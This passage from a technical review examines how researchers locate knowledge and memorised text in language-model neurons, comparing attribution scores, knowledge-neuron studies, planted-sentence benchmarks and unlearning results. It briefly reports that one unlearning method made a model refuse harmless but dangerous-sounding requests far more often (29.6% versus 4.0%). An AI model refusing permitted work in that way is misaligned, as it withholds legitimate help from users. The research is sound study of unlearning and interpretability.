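roughly the number of equally likely options the model seems to be choosing between at each token. A low value means that the model finds the text predictable. The original Vicuna had a perplexity of about 16 on harmful text. After SafeLLM it was 2.9 billion on the AdvBench requests and between 12 and 22 million on the new questions. For the other two models, the values ranged from 3 million to 7.9 billion.

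Vicuna's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,000. The edited Vicuna has a perplexity of 22 million on harmful answers, which means it gives the average token a probability almost 700 times lower than uniform guessing would. Missing knowledge can't explain this, because a model trained on English text that never mentioned forgery would still predict most words in instructions for forging money quite well. Its perplexity might be somewhat above 16, but nowhere near 32,000. Unlearning is supposed to imitate such a model, and SafeLLM overshoots that target by a factor of perhaps a million. To make a text this improbable, a model has to respond to it differently from other text, so something about the harmful content must still be in the weights.

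The perplexity figures are also hard to reconcile with an edit aimed at single tokens. Suppose that SafeLLM lowered the probability of each target token to one in a billion, which is lower than in most of the examples Li and colleagues print, and left all other tokens alone. It would then have to suppress about four in five tokens to reach an average perplexity of 22 million. Either Li and colleagues computed perplexity only over the harmful words, or the edit also made most of the ordinary words in harmful answers improbable.

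Zhang, Yang and colleagues found similar numbers for methods that explicitly train a model to avoid harmful answers. Safe Unlearning raised the perplexity of those answers from about 2 to 860,000 on Mistral-7B and 1.7 million on Llama-3.1-8B. With DPO on Mistral, changing one training setting raised the perplexity from 83 to 20 million. The model answered none of the plain harmful requests with either setting, but the higher-perplexity version was more robust to the jailbreaks they tried. Zhang, Yang and colleagues take high perplexity as a sign of thorough unlearning. But since one setting can change perplexity by a factor of more than 200,000, it seems to reflect how strongly training suppressed the answers more than how much knowledge is left.

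They also found that training on 100 harmful requests raised perplexity on the answers to 100 different ones almost as much, to 760,000 on Mistral. They call this a ripple effect, and suggest that a model unlearning the steps for theft may also unlearn how to build a bomb. Their own analysis showed that harmful answers share stock phrases and common steps, and that the model's internal vectors for them form a cluster separate from those for harmless answers. A simpler explanation could therefore be that training teaches the model to avoid anything in that cluster without removing what it knows about any particular subject. This would also explain why Safe Unlearning made Llama-3.1 refuse 29.6% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 4.0%. Li and colleagues did not report refusals of this kind for SafeLLM.

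When asked related factual questions, the edited Vicuna could still explain what a computer virus is and describe the medical use of a drug that had featured in an answer about poisoning. The paper presents this as proof that the edit is selective, but it also shows that much of the information behind a harmful answer remains in the model.

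## What other scores pick out neurons, and what does each one measure?

SafeLLM ranks tokens by direct contribution, which leaves out later layers, and picks a layer by ablation, which doesn't distinguish between neurons in that layer. Most other scores for ranking individual neurons belong to one of four families. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) compared all four on texts that models had memorised almost word for word, such as software licences and famous quotations.

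### Four families of score

Take a memorised text whose first part serves as the prompt and whose remaining $T$ tokens the model has to reproduce. Let $m_{i,t}$ be the activation of neuron $i$ when the model predicts token $t$. The cheapest score multiplies the size of the activation by the length of the value vector:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |m_{i,t}|\,\|v_i\|$$

This score is the average length of the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. The factor $\|v_i\|$ is needed because an activation has no fixed scale. In a gated layer, doubling $k_i$ and halving $v_i$ doubles the activation but leaves the layer's output unchanged. One forward pass gives the score for every neuron in the model. The score doesn't depend on which word comes next or on what later layers do with the vector. Scores based on activation size are still common in safety work. For example, *SafeNexus*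 (2026) uses them to look for safety neurons in models that take several kinds of input, and keeps the neurons it finds for every kind.

The most direct score comes from switching neurons off one at a time. Let $\ell$ be the model's average loss on the text, meaning the average of $-\log P$ over the $T$ tokens. Then

$$S_i = \ell_{\,m_i = 0} - \ell.$$

This is ablation applied to single neurons, so it includes the effects of later layers but needs a separate run for each neuron.

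Integrated gradients avoid most of these runs. A gradient measures how fast the output would change if a neuron's activation changed slightly, and one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all neurons at once. But a gradient describes only tiny changes around the current activation, while switching a neuron off is a large one. The method therefore adds up gradients along the way from zero to the actual value. Chang and colleagues scale all the activations $m$ of one layer together by a factor $\alpha$, and let $P(\alpha m)$ be the probability of the correct token at each stage:

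$$S_i = m_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha m)}{\partial m_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, they replace the integral with an average over 20 values of $\alpha$, then average the scores over the $T$ tokens. For any one token, the scores of all the neurons in a layer add up to $P(m) - P(0)$, the change in probability from switching the whole layer on. Because the gradients pass through the rest of the network, each score includes the effects of later layers.

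The fourth family comes from pruning, the practice of shrinking a network by removing parts it can do without. Each neuron gets a multiplier $z_i$ between 0 and 1, called a mask. The model's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only the masks. In the version called Slimming, it minimises

$$\ell(z) + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

All masks start at 1. The second term pushes them towards zero, while the first keeps them high for neurons the model needs to reproduce the text. The final value of $z_i$ is the neuron's score. But many masks end at intermediate values, and a value of 0.4 doesn't tell us much about what happens when the neuron is fully on or fully off.

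Hard Concrete fixes this by making the masks random during training. Each neuron has a trainable number $a_i$, and at every step the method draws a random $u_i$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$\hat z_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{u_i}{1-u_i} + \log a_i\right)\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A small $\beta$ pushes the result towards one end or the other. The method then stretches the range slightly, to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and cuts off whatever falls outside 0 and 1, so that many masks are exactly 0 or exactly 1. The penalty is on the expected number of masks that aren't zero, and the final score is $\sigma(\log a_i)$.

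Chang and colleagues timed all the methods on Pythia-6.9B, which has about 524,000 feed-forward neurons. They used one text of 80 tokens, 48 of which the model had to reproduce.

| Score | Time for one text | Depends on the specific output? | Includes effects through later layers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation size × value-vector length | 0.3 seconds | No | No |
| Slimming | 12 seconds | Yes | Yes |
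| Hard Concrete | 1 minute | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | 43 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Zeroing one neuron at a time | 8.5 hours | Yes | Yes |

Training a mask is faster than computing integrated gradients because every training step updates the masks of all neurons in all layers, for all 48 tokens. Integrated gradients need 20 steps for each layer and each token, or about 31,000 gradient computations in total. However, the masks' results depend heavily on settings such as $\lambda$ and the learning rate, which must be tuned first.

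### How two scores can disagree about one neuron

Suppose two neurons, A and B, both have an activation of 1 and a value vector of length 1, and a later layer combines their outputs into a signal for the target word. In one model the signal is $\min(1, A+B)$, so either neuron is enough. In another model the signal is $A \times B$, so both are necessary. With both neurons on, the signal is 1 in either model. The table gives the score of neuron A, with effects measured on the signal.

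| Score of neuron A | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Activation size × value-vector length | 1 | 1 |
| Zeroing A alone | 0 | 1 |
| Activation × gradient at the actual value | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, whole layer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hard Concrete mask, small penalty | 1 or 0, by chance | 1 |

When either neuron alone is enough to produce the word, zeroing A changes nothing because B still supplies the full signal. The plain gradient is also zero, since the signal has already reached its maximum. Integrated gradients, however, give both neurons equal credit, because the signal is still growing while $\alpha$ is below one half. A mask needs to keep only one of the two, and which one it keeps depends on random noise during training. An edit guided by that mask would change only that neuron, and the other would still produce the word.

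But integrated gradients give 0.5 in both models, so they can't show whether an edit has to change one neuron or two. Real models may well contain the redundant arrangement. According to *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025), researchers have found different sets of neurons that encode the same fact, and call them "degenerate knowledge neurons". Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that fully explaining how $n$ components work together would require testing every combination, which takes $2^n$ runs.

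### Knowledge neurons in BERT

The best-known use of integrated gradients on feed-forward neurons is Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They studied the base version of BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in blanks, with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. A fact has three parts, such as Ireland, capital and Dublin, and BERT has to fill the blank in "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each neuron, Dai and colleagues define the score

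$$\text{Attr}(m_i) = m_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha m_i)}{\partial m_i}\, d\alpha,$$

where $P(\alpha m_i)$ is the probability of the right answer when neuron $i$ has its activation set to $\alpha m_i$. They compute it only at the position of the blank, using 20 steps.

Read literally, this formula changes one neuron at a time, and the integral of a derivative is just the difference between the two ends:

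$$\text{Attr}(m_i) = P(m_i) - P(0).$$

That is exactly the drop in probability from zeroing the neuron, so the score would also miss redundant neurons. Dai and colleagues almost certainly computed something else, because they report that scoring a fact with nine prompts took 13.3 seconds on average. Scaling each neuron separately would require about 6.6 million gradients in that time, while scaling a whole layer at once, as Chang and colleagues do, requires about 2,200.

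A neuron may score highly on one prompt because it responds to the grammar or to a particular word rather than to the fact. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues used an average of 8.63 paraphrases of each fact. For each prompt, they listed the neurons with at least 0.2 times the highest score, then kept those that appeared in more than a set share of the lists. They started this share at 70% and adjusted it in steps of 5 percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact was between 2 and 5.

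Across 27,738 facts, Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, most of them in the top layers. Their procedure would have returned between two and five neurons regardless of how BERT stores facts, so the average doesn't show that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts of different types shared only 0.09. When they ranked neurons by raw activation instead, facts of different types shared 1.92 neurons out of about four.

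Dai et al. then changed the neurons' activations and measured the effect on the probability of the right answer. Setting the knowledge neurons to zero lowered it by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. For the neurons with the highest raw activations, zeroing lowered it by 1.47% and doubling lowered it by 1.27%. These are relative changes, so an answer with a probability of 0.5 would fall to about 0.35 when the knowledge neurons are off. A handful of neurons out of 36,864 clearly has an influence, but most of the answer's probability remains without them. The effect may not carry over to other models and prompts. In *Darkness Visible* (2026), zeroing the 20 neurons that Dai's score ranked highest in one layer raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 points on average over 20 prompts.

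Dai and colleagues also collected new sentences from the web to see when the neurons fire. In sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, with the second blanked out, the average activation was 0.485. In sentences that mentioned only the first, with a random word blanked out, it was 0.019. They conclude that text expressing the fact activates the neurons. But the missing word is always a name in the first group and a random word in the second, so a neuron that responds whenever a city name is due would produce the same result.

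Their two editing experiments were early attempts at the goals of later unlearning methods. To change a fact, they subtracted the old answer's word vector from the value vectors of its knowledge neurons and added eight times the new answer's vector. BERT then gave the new answer in 34.4% of cases and dropped the old one in 48.5%. The same edit to random neurons never produced the new answer.

To erase a whole type of fact, they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among facts of that type and set their value vectors to zero. The table shows BERT's perplexity on the erased facts.

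| Erased type of fact | Before | After | Change on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | +1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | +4.3% |
| Place of work | 58 | 140 | +10.1% |

The edit is selective, since predictions of other facts worsened much less. But BERT predicted people's birthplaces poorly even before the edit, with a perplexity of 1,450. It predicted their citizenship best, and the edit removed little of that knowledge, raising the model's uncertainty from the equivalent of 28 equally likely options to 38. Dai and colleagues call these studies preliminary and note that they tested only facts with one-word answers.

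### Longer answers and gated layers

Harmful answers are many words long. The models that write them generate text from left to right, and most have gated layers. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) adapted Dai's method to this setting in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* and tested it mainly on Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model.

The method handles long answers by turning each question into a multiple-choice one, with answers to other questions on the same subject as the wrong options. The model replies with a single letter, so one probability represents the whole answer. Gated layers multiply two factors, and the method scales only the ungated one, $x \cdot k_i$, from zero because this gave better neurons. By the paper's own definitions, the choice should make no difference, since only the product of the two factors reaches the value vector. The observed difference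 may come from scaling the gate before it passes through the Swish function.

The integrated gradients for three versions of each prompt, added together, give the first ranking. Two filters then remove neurons that aren't specific to the question. One multiplies each score by

$$\log\frac{N}{n_i + 1},$$

where $N$ is the number of questions and $n_i$ is the number for which neuron $i$ scored highly. With 500 questions, a neuron that scored highly for one of them gets about eight times the weight of a neuron that did so for half. The other filter discards any neuron that scored highly for more than 30% of the questions. Many of these promote punctuation, common words or the option letters themselves, which is hardly surprising when every answer is a letter. Between 12 and 17 neurons remain per question on average, and finding them took about two minutes on three graphics processors.

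Chen and colleagues tested the neurons by setting them to zero and comparing how much the right answer's probability changed for the original questions and for unrelated ones. The change was 36 times as large for the original questions on a set of 600 factual questions in six languages, and 5.6 times as large on a set of 552 questions in six school subjects. Dai's method, adapted to multiple choice, had ratios of only 1.8 and 1.0. Almost all of the improvement comes from the filters. Without them, the new method's ratios were 2.2 and 1.1. The weighting raised them to 8.5 and 1.8, and discarding the common neurons raised them to 36 and 5.6. Integrated gradients alone mostly found neurons that matter for any multiple-choice question.

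The ratio can also be high even when the effect is small, because it depends on how little the unrelated questions change. Zeroing the neurons changed the model's chosen answer for 24.8% of the language questions and 18.2% of the school questions, so the model usually gave the same answer as before. It's also unclear how similar picking a letter is to writing the answer. A model could recognise the right step in a dangerous procedure among four options without being able to write out the procedure, and the two tasks may use different neurons.

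Other methods score the full answer. Chang and colleagues average the integrated gradients over its tokens, while *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) uses the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities as the output to explain. With logarithms, a fall in probability from 0.01 to 0.001 counts as much as one from 0.9 to 0.09, so low-probability tokens influence the ranking more than they would with raw probabilities.

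### What researchers use now

Dai's score is still in use. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) relies on it to find neurons that hold knowledge about social bias, and *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) applies integrated gradients to Llama 3, though it names this as the most expensive step. Much recent work has moved to cheaper scores that compare two inputs. One of these is attribution patching, which *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) applies to single neurons. Take a sentence about "keys", which needs the verb "are", and a copy with "key", which needs "is". Let $F$ be the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. Then

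$$S_i = \big(m_i(\text{keys}) - m_i(\text{key})\big)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial m_i}.$$

A neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between the two sentences and the choice of verb depends on that activation. A neuron that supports all English text is equally active in both, so its score is close to zero. Using the score on harmful text would require pairing each dangerous request with a harmless near-copy. Scoring every neuron in the model takes two forward passes and one backward pass. But the score depends on the gradient at a single point, so, like the plain gradient in the example above, it misses redundant neurons. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues recommend gradient scores as a first step to narrow down candidates, and warn that these scores don't prove a neuron is necessary.

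In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) keep the formula but compute the gradient with a method called RelP. On the backward pass, they treat the attention weights, the normalisation factor and part of the Swish function as constants, which makes the network behave like a linear one around the given input. They also halve the gradient wherever a gated layer multiplies two quantities, so that the same contribution isn't counted twice. In Llama-3.1-8B, they kept the highest-scoring neurons and set all others to their average activations. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form. RelP beat integrated gradients with one backward pass instead of ten, even without paired sentences. Still, choosing between "is" and "are" in templated sentences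 is a much narrower task than writing a harmful answer.

Different scores can select neurons in quite different parts of the same model. Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, studied MiniGPT-4, which describes pictures using Llama-2-7B. They erased an object such as a bear from a picture, kept the neurons whose activations fell most, and filtered these by activation times gradient. Most of the selected neurons were in the middle and later layers. An earlier gradient method picked neurons mainly in the early layers, and one based on activations and weights picked them almost entirely in the last layer.

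The layers where high-scoring neurons appear also depend on the model. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026), these neurons were somewhat more common in the middle layers of two Gemma models but spread over all layers of two Qwen3 models, and within each model the pattern was much the same for every task. Scoring only the position where the model predicts the word can also miss neurons that contribute to the prediction. On ordinary web text, *ADAG* (2026) found that the first-layer neuron contributing most to a word was at an earlier position more than half the time.

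Learned masks have also improved. Slimming and Hard Concrete have to be trained again for every number of neurons one might want to keep. Matryoshka Attribution, which Arora, Acharya and colleagues published in September 2026, learns a single ranking for all sizes. Each component has a score $s_i$. At every training step the method draws a random budget $k$ and sets the masks to

$$z_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k),$$

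choosing $c_k$ so that the masks add up to $k$. Each component then outputs a mixture of its own value, with weight $z_i$, and its value on a second, contrasting input. Training raises the scores of components that help the model keep its original answer. The first training step gives, on average, a reweighted form of integrated gradients, and later steps correct it by taking into account which other components are switched on.

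The method leads the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard comparison of such rankings, with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark keeps only the top-ranked components, in increasingly large shares, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. A score of 1 would mean the kept components match the full model at every size, so 5.6 means they favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. Arora, Acharya and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and add a measure of how often small sets of components still get the answer right. On that measure, their standard version is sometimes ahead of integrated gradients and sometimes slightly behind.

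The new method and the weaker gradient methods largely agreed on how to rank whole attention heads, but disagreed on how to rank whole feed-forward layers, which are the parts that SafeLLM and similar methods edit.

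## Do the scores find the right neurons when the answer is known?

If integrated gradients and a learned mask pick the same 50 neurons for a piece of text, that is weak evidence that the text is stored there, because both scores could favour those neurons for some other reason. If they disagree, the rankings don't show which one is wrong. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) call this check circular because it measures only how well two methods agree. Editing the chosen neurons isn't conclusive either. Chang and colleagues point out that gradient training can change what a model writes even when it works on the wrong weights.

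A proper test needs content whose location researchers chose in advance, like the material that Lee and colleagues trained into specific value vectors. Chang and colleagues had already built such a test, called INJ (for "inject"), and paired it with a second test, DEL (for "delete"), which uses text that models had memorised in ordinary training.

### Planting a sentence and looking for it

INJ uses 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and models whose training data predates 2021. For each sentence, Chang and colleagues took a separate copy of the model and trained only a random 1% of its value vectors until the loss fell below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for each correct token. They then used each scoring method to select 1% of the neurons in every layer and measured its recall, the share of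 neurons with trained vectors that it found. In another version, they trained only 0.1% of the vectors for each sentence and selected 0.1% of the neurons.

The table gives recall in per cent for the largest and smallest models tested. Pythia is a family of open models trained on a public collection of text.

| Score | Pythia-6.9B, 1% planted | Pythia-6.9B, 0.1% planted | GPT-2 (124M), 1% planted | GPT-2 (124M), 0.1% planted |
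|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 36.8 | 46.4 | 49.5 | 56.4 |
| Slimming | 39.9 | 48.5 | 48.1 | 58.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 12.8 | 29.3 | 20.5 | 53.5 |
| Zeroing one neuron at a time | too slow | too slow | 24.9 | 54.1 |
| Activation size × value-vector length | 7.9 | 34.0 | 3.0 | 11.1 |
| Chance | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Every score does far better than chance, so the scores do detect something about where the sentence was stored. But they also select many wrong neurons. Hard Concrete selected about 5,240 neurons in Pythia-6.9B, one per cent of the total. About 1,930 of these were planted neurons, and the other 3,310 had nothing to do with the sentence. Integrated gradients, the basis of the "knowledge neurons" work, got about seven in eight wrong.

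Selecting more neurons raises recall but also adds false positives. With 0.1% of neurons planted, Hard Concrete found 82.3% of them when it could select 0.5% of each layer. It selected 2,620 neurons to find about 430 planted ones, so five in six selections were wrong. An unlearning method that edited every selected neuron would therefore mostly change neurons outside the planted set.

Masks probably do best because training adjusts all of them together, whereas the other methods judge each neuron more or less separately. The order of the remaining methods is less stable. Activation size came last with 1% planted, but with 0.1% planted it beat integrated gradients in both Pythia models (34.0% against 29.3% in the larger one), even though it ignores which word comes next. This may be because injection changes only value vectors, and the activation-size score includes each value vector's length.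 When a tenth as many vectors have to hold the same sentence, each one must change more and may well become unusually long. If so, the score was partly detecting a side effect of the planting that learning text in ordinary training doesn't necessarily produce.

The selection rule also helped the methods. Chang and colleagues spread the planted neurons evenly across the layers, and the methods selected an equal share from each layer. When the methods instead ranked neurons across the whole model, they mostly chose from the lower layers, and recall usually fell. For Pythia-6.9B with 0.1% of neurons planted, recall fell from 46.4% to 28.7% for Hard Concrete and from 29.3% to 19.7% for integrated gradients. Someone tracing harmful text doesn't know how the relevant neurons are distributed across the layers, so the lower figures are probably the fairer guide.

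On the other hand, recall may understate how good the scores are. Chang and colleagues assume that every vector they trained helps to store the sentence, though they acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed. The gradient for a value vector is proportional to its neuron's activation, so if a randomly chosen neuron barely activates on the sentence, its value vector gets little training signal. Leaving out such a neuron lowers a score's recall, even if the neuron contributes nothing.

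### Switching off neurons for text the model already knows

In DEL, the correct neurons are not known in advance. Chang and colleagues collected 505 passages that each of two Pythia models could reproduce almost word for word, and 105 for GPT-2-XL, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. For each passage, they switched off the highest-scoring neurons in every layer except the lowest, then measured how many of the passage's tokens the model still predicted correctly, how many it predicted correctly in the other memorised passages, and its perplexity on ordinary text. If the highest-scoring neurons were the passage's own, switching them off would lower the first measure without changing the other two.

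These are the results for Pythia-6.9B with 0.5% of each layer's neurons switched off, about 2,500 in total:

| Score | Accuracy lost on the target passage (points) | Accuracy lost on other memorised passages (points) | Change in perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 | 14.7 | 0.52 |
| Slimming | 48.7 | 11.3 | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.3 | 4.9 | 0.37 |
| Activation size × value-vector length | 26.8 | 8.1 | 0.45 |
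| Random neurons | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Hard Concrete erased the most, lowering accuracy on the target passage from almost 100% to about 42%. But the model also lost, on average, about one in seven tokens of every other passage it had memorised. Its perplexity on ordinary text, originally 5.24, shifted by a tenth. Integrated gradients erased much less of the target but did less damage for each percentage point of accuracy it removed. None of the scores erased most of the target passage without damaging the others.

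Some of the 42% that remained comes from guessing rather than memory, because the model receives the correct preceding words at each step of the test, and some words in any English passage are easy to guess from those.

In GPT-2-XL, Hard Concrete was much more selective, taking 57.1 points off the target and 4.8 off the other passages. But the passages were of a different kind, so this doesn't show that smaller models store memorised text more separately. Chang and colleagues' automatic search found few passages that GPT-2-XL had memorised, so they chose most of the test passages by hand from poems, speeches, licences and lists.

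The hand-picked set does show which passages were damaged together. Switching off the neurons for one postal address also damaged other addresses. Poems, Shakespeare and the Bible interfered with each other, and a single small group of neurons affected both the order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets. Hard Concrete may fail to separate the neurons for related passages, or the model may use the same neurons for all of them. DEL can't distinguish between these explanations, which have opposite implications for unlearning, because a better score would fix the first problem but no score could separate passages that share the same neurons.

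Scoring neurons by zeroing them one at a time was less effective for erasing the target than either kind of mask in the two models where it was practical for Chang and colleagues to run it. The separate effects of neurons evidently don't predict the effect of turning many off at once, as one would expect if some neurons can compensate for the loss of others.

Chang and colleagues also used DEL to test whether a passage is stored in one layer. In GPT-2-XL they switched off about 300 neurons, chosen by integrated gradients, either spread over 47 layers or all in a single layer. Spreading them out erased much more of the target passage. Only the lowest layer rivalled it, and switching off neurons there badly damaged the other passages too. Switching off five times as many neurons in a single layer above the lowest few still erased less than the spread-out selection. This casts some doubt on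 methods like SafeLLM, which picks one layer, although rewriting value vectors is more flexible than switching neurons off, so a single layer might be enough.

### How other studies locate memorised text

INJ and DEL search only the feed-forward neurons. Chang and colleagues list this as a limitation, and later work suggests it is serious.

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, studied one small model, GPT-Neo 125M. They compared 442 paragraphs that the model could complete perfectly for 50 tokens with more than 12,000 that it could not. The gradients for memorised paragraphs were concentrated more in the lower layers, in both the attention and feed-forward parts. An attention head in layer 1 stood out when they computed gradients for an objective that makes memorised paragraphs less likely and keeps other text unchanged. (An attention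 layer has several heads, each of which draws on particular earlier words.) This head draws mostly on rare words. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature for looking up the rest.

To check the location, they trained only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. Ten steps of this removed memorised paragraphs at least as well as training every weight, with less damage to other text, while training a random 0.1% achieved little. But the check is close to circular. A large gradient means that a small change to the weight has a large effect on the objective, and the test makes small changes to these weights to reduce that same objective. The result therefore shows that changing these weights is an efficient way to remove the paragraphs, but not that the paragraphs are stored in them.

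Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, come closer to asking which weights training used to learn a passage. Instead of scoring only the finished model, they follow Pythia models through training. If a training step on a passage subtracts $u_j$ from weight $j$, and $\Phi_j$ is the average gradient of the passage's loss for that weight during the step, then the weight's share of the change in loss is

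$$I_j = -\Phi_j\,u_j.$$

The shares of all the weights add up to the change in loss, so a strongly negative share means that the change to that weight accounted for much of the fall in loss. The real training runs are too large to analyse in full, so Eichin and colleagues simulated training steps at saved checkpoints with the passages added. They had to estimate part of the optimiser's state.

For memorised passages, learning was spread through the whole model but strongest in the lower layers and in the feed-forward parts, which fits the memory reading. However, most of the weights that mattered most when removed were in attention layers. In Pythia-1B, Eichin and colleagues set to zero the weights with the most negative shares, as few as two in every 100,000, and the model could no longer recite any of the memorised passages, with little harm to its predictions on other text. Zeroing one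 attention head in the lowest layer left only 6 of the 64 passages intact, although it also raised perplexity on other text by nearly 30%.

One head can hardly store 64 unrelated passages. More likely, it does something that reciting any passage requires, such as finding the right cue in the prompt. If so, the head is necessary for reciting the passages but doesn't store them. The same search found no such head in models of 1.4 billion parameters or more.

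Attention heads also matter in the models that Chang and colleagues used for DEL. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) trained on-off switches for the heads, to remove as many as possible without making the model worse at predicting Wikipedia text. It did not use memorised passages to choose the heads. In GPT-2-XL, this removed 729 of 1,200 heads, and the number of passages the model could recite for 32 tokens fell from 5,540 to 473. In Pythia-6.9B, it removed 374 of 1,024 heads, and the number fell from 20,000 to 3,500. Perplexity on a separate part of the Wikipedia text improved slightly in both models.

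These drops are larger than the 57.7 points in DEL, but the measures are very different. A passage counts as recited only if all 32 tokens are right. If a model got each token right 93% of the time, independently, it would recite only about 10% of passages. A small loss of confidence at each token can therefore cause a drop of 90%. Even tiny numerical differences between computers probably matter, and may be why Eichin and colleagues couldn't reproduce 10% to 20% of the passages on a public list of text that Pythia models had memorised.

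Removing the same number of heads at random also cut recitation heavily, to 330 passages in GPT-2-XL and 4,751 in Pythia-6.9B, but it ruined the models' general predictions. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorisation is spread across the attention heads, because removing different sets of heads reduced it each time. Their results also suggest that exact recitation is easy to disrupt, even without knowing where anything is stored.

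### Memory that relies on ordinary language ability

It might be a mistake to look for a separate store of memorised text. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, argue that models partly reconstruct memorised text with the same machinery they use for any other text. They took saved checkpoints of Pythia models and continued ordinary training in two copies, adding new passages, repeated at intervals, to the data for only one. Comparing the copies shows how the passages changed the model, but it doesn't establish where the model stores them, because all the weights could change.

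Huang and colleagues compared two copies of a 160-million-parameter model, only one of which had memorised certain passages. The other copy still predicted about a quarter of the tokens in those passages correctly. For the rest, they gave both copies the same prompt and transplanted internal vectors, one layer at a time, from the first copy into the second. This could make the second copy produce the next one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four, so no single layer's state carried the whole passage.

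They then transplanted only the *input* to an attention or feed-forward layer and let the second copy's own weights process it. In most layers, this preserved more than half of the effect, so weights that had never learned the passage could produce much of it. Only about 30% remained in a few low layers (feed-forward layers 1 and 3, and attention layers 1 and 4). Those are the best candidates for where the passages are stored, although memorised and general contributions are mixed even in these layers. Stoehr and Eichin also point to lower layers.

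Other results support the same conclusion. Later training checkpoints, which are better at language, memorised longer stretches of text. Ordinary passages were usually easier to memorise than the same words in random order. Many memorised tokens depended more on nearby grammar, as a closing bracket depends on the opening one, than on the prompt that triggers the passage.

The late layers seem to be mostly involved in producing output. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) read predictions out of each layer in several models and found that the probability of the right token rises sharply in the last layers for both memorised and unmemorised text. A score that singles out late neurons for a memorised passage may therefore be picking out neurons that help produce output in general.

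Huang and colleagues also tested whether varied prompts could recover a passage after it had been removed. On GPT-Neo 125M, they applied three removal methods, including the sparse training from Stoehr's study and switching off selected neurons. They then tried about 1,000 variations of each prompt, shifted by a few words or with one word replaced by a similar one. With neurons switched off, the model reproduced an average of 4 tokens of the passage when given the original prompt, but up to 14 with shifted prompts and 11 with reworded ones. For sparse training, the figures were 23, 36 and 34. Some of the increase comes from taking the best of many attempts, but removing what one prompt activates evidently leaves other ways to produce the text. Switching off neurons worked best, but it often made the model repeat itself on the varied prompts, which suggests damage to its general ability to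 write.

### Is planted text like learned text?

The case for INJ depends on whether a score that finds planted sentences would also find naturally learned ones. Planted sentences should be easier to find, because INJ confines each one to a small share of one type of weight, whereas ordinary training can use every weight, including attention. INJ also trains the model on the sentence alone until the model knows it almost perfectly. Boglioni and colleagues criticise this because it doesn't balance the new sentence against general language modelling.

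A passage memorised in ordinary training, among billions of other words, may be stored quite differently from a sentence trained into random neurons in isolation. Huang and colleagues found that after seeing a passage once in a batch of 128 examples, Pythia-6.9B could recite at most about 12 tokens of it. Pythia's actual training used batches of 1,024, which makes memorising a passage from one exposure even less likely. Eichin and colleagues found that updates from other data keep weakening the model's memory of frequently repeated passages, especially in the lower layers, so the model has to keep relearning them.

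Some evidence supports INJ. Huang and colleagues found that models can still memorise passages when the attention heads are frozen, so storage outside attention is at least possible in more realistic training. Even though DEL's passages come from real training, it ranks the methods in much the same order as INJ, with masks ahead of integrated gradients and activation size usually last. The two benchmarks agree less on how well each method performs.

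The way content is planted can also favour some methods. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, ran a similar test on whole layers. They trained small 12-layer models to classify text, gave 15% of the training examples wrong labels for the models to memorise, and allowed this task to change only two layers. Replacing layers with ones from a model trained on the correct labels identified the two layers almost perfectly. Gradients and classifiers trained on the internal vectors ranked one of the two layers first only about 60% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Dankers and Titov warn that replacement did so well partly because it works layer by layer, as the planting did. Similarly, INJ may favour masks because it plants content neuron by neuron and masks switch neurons on and off.

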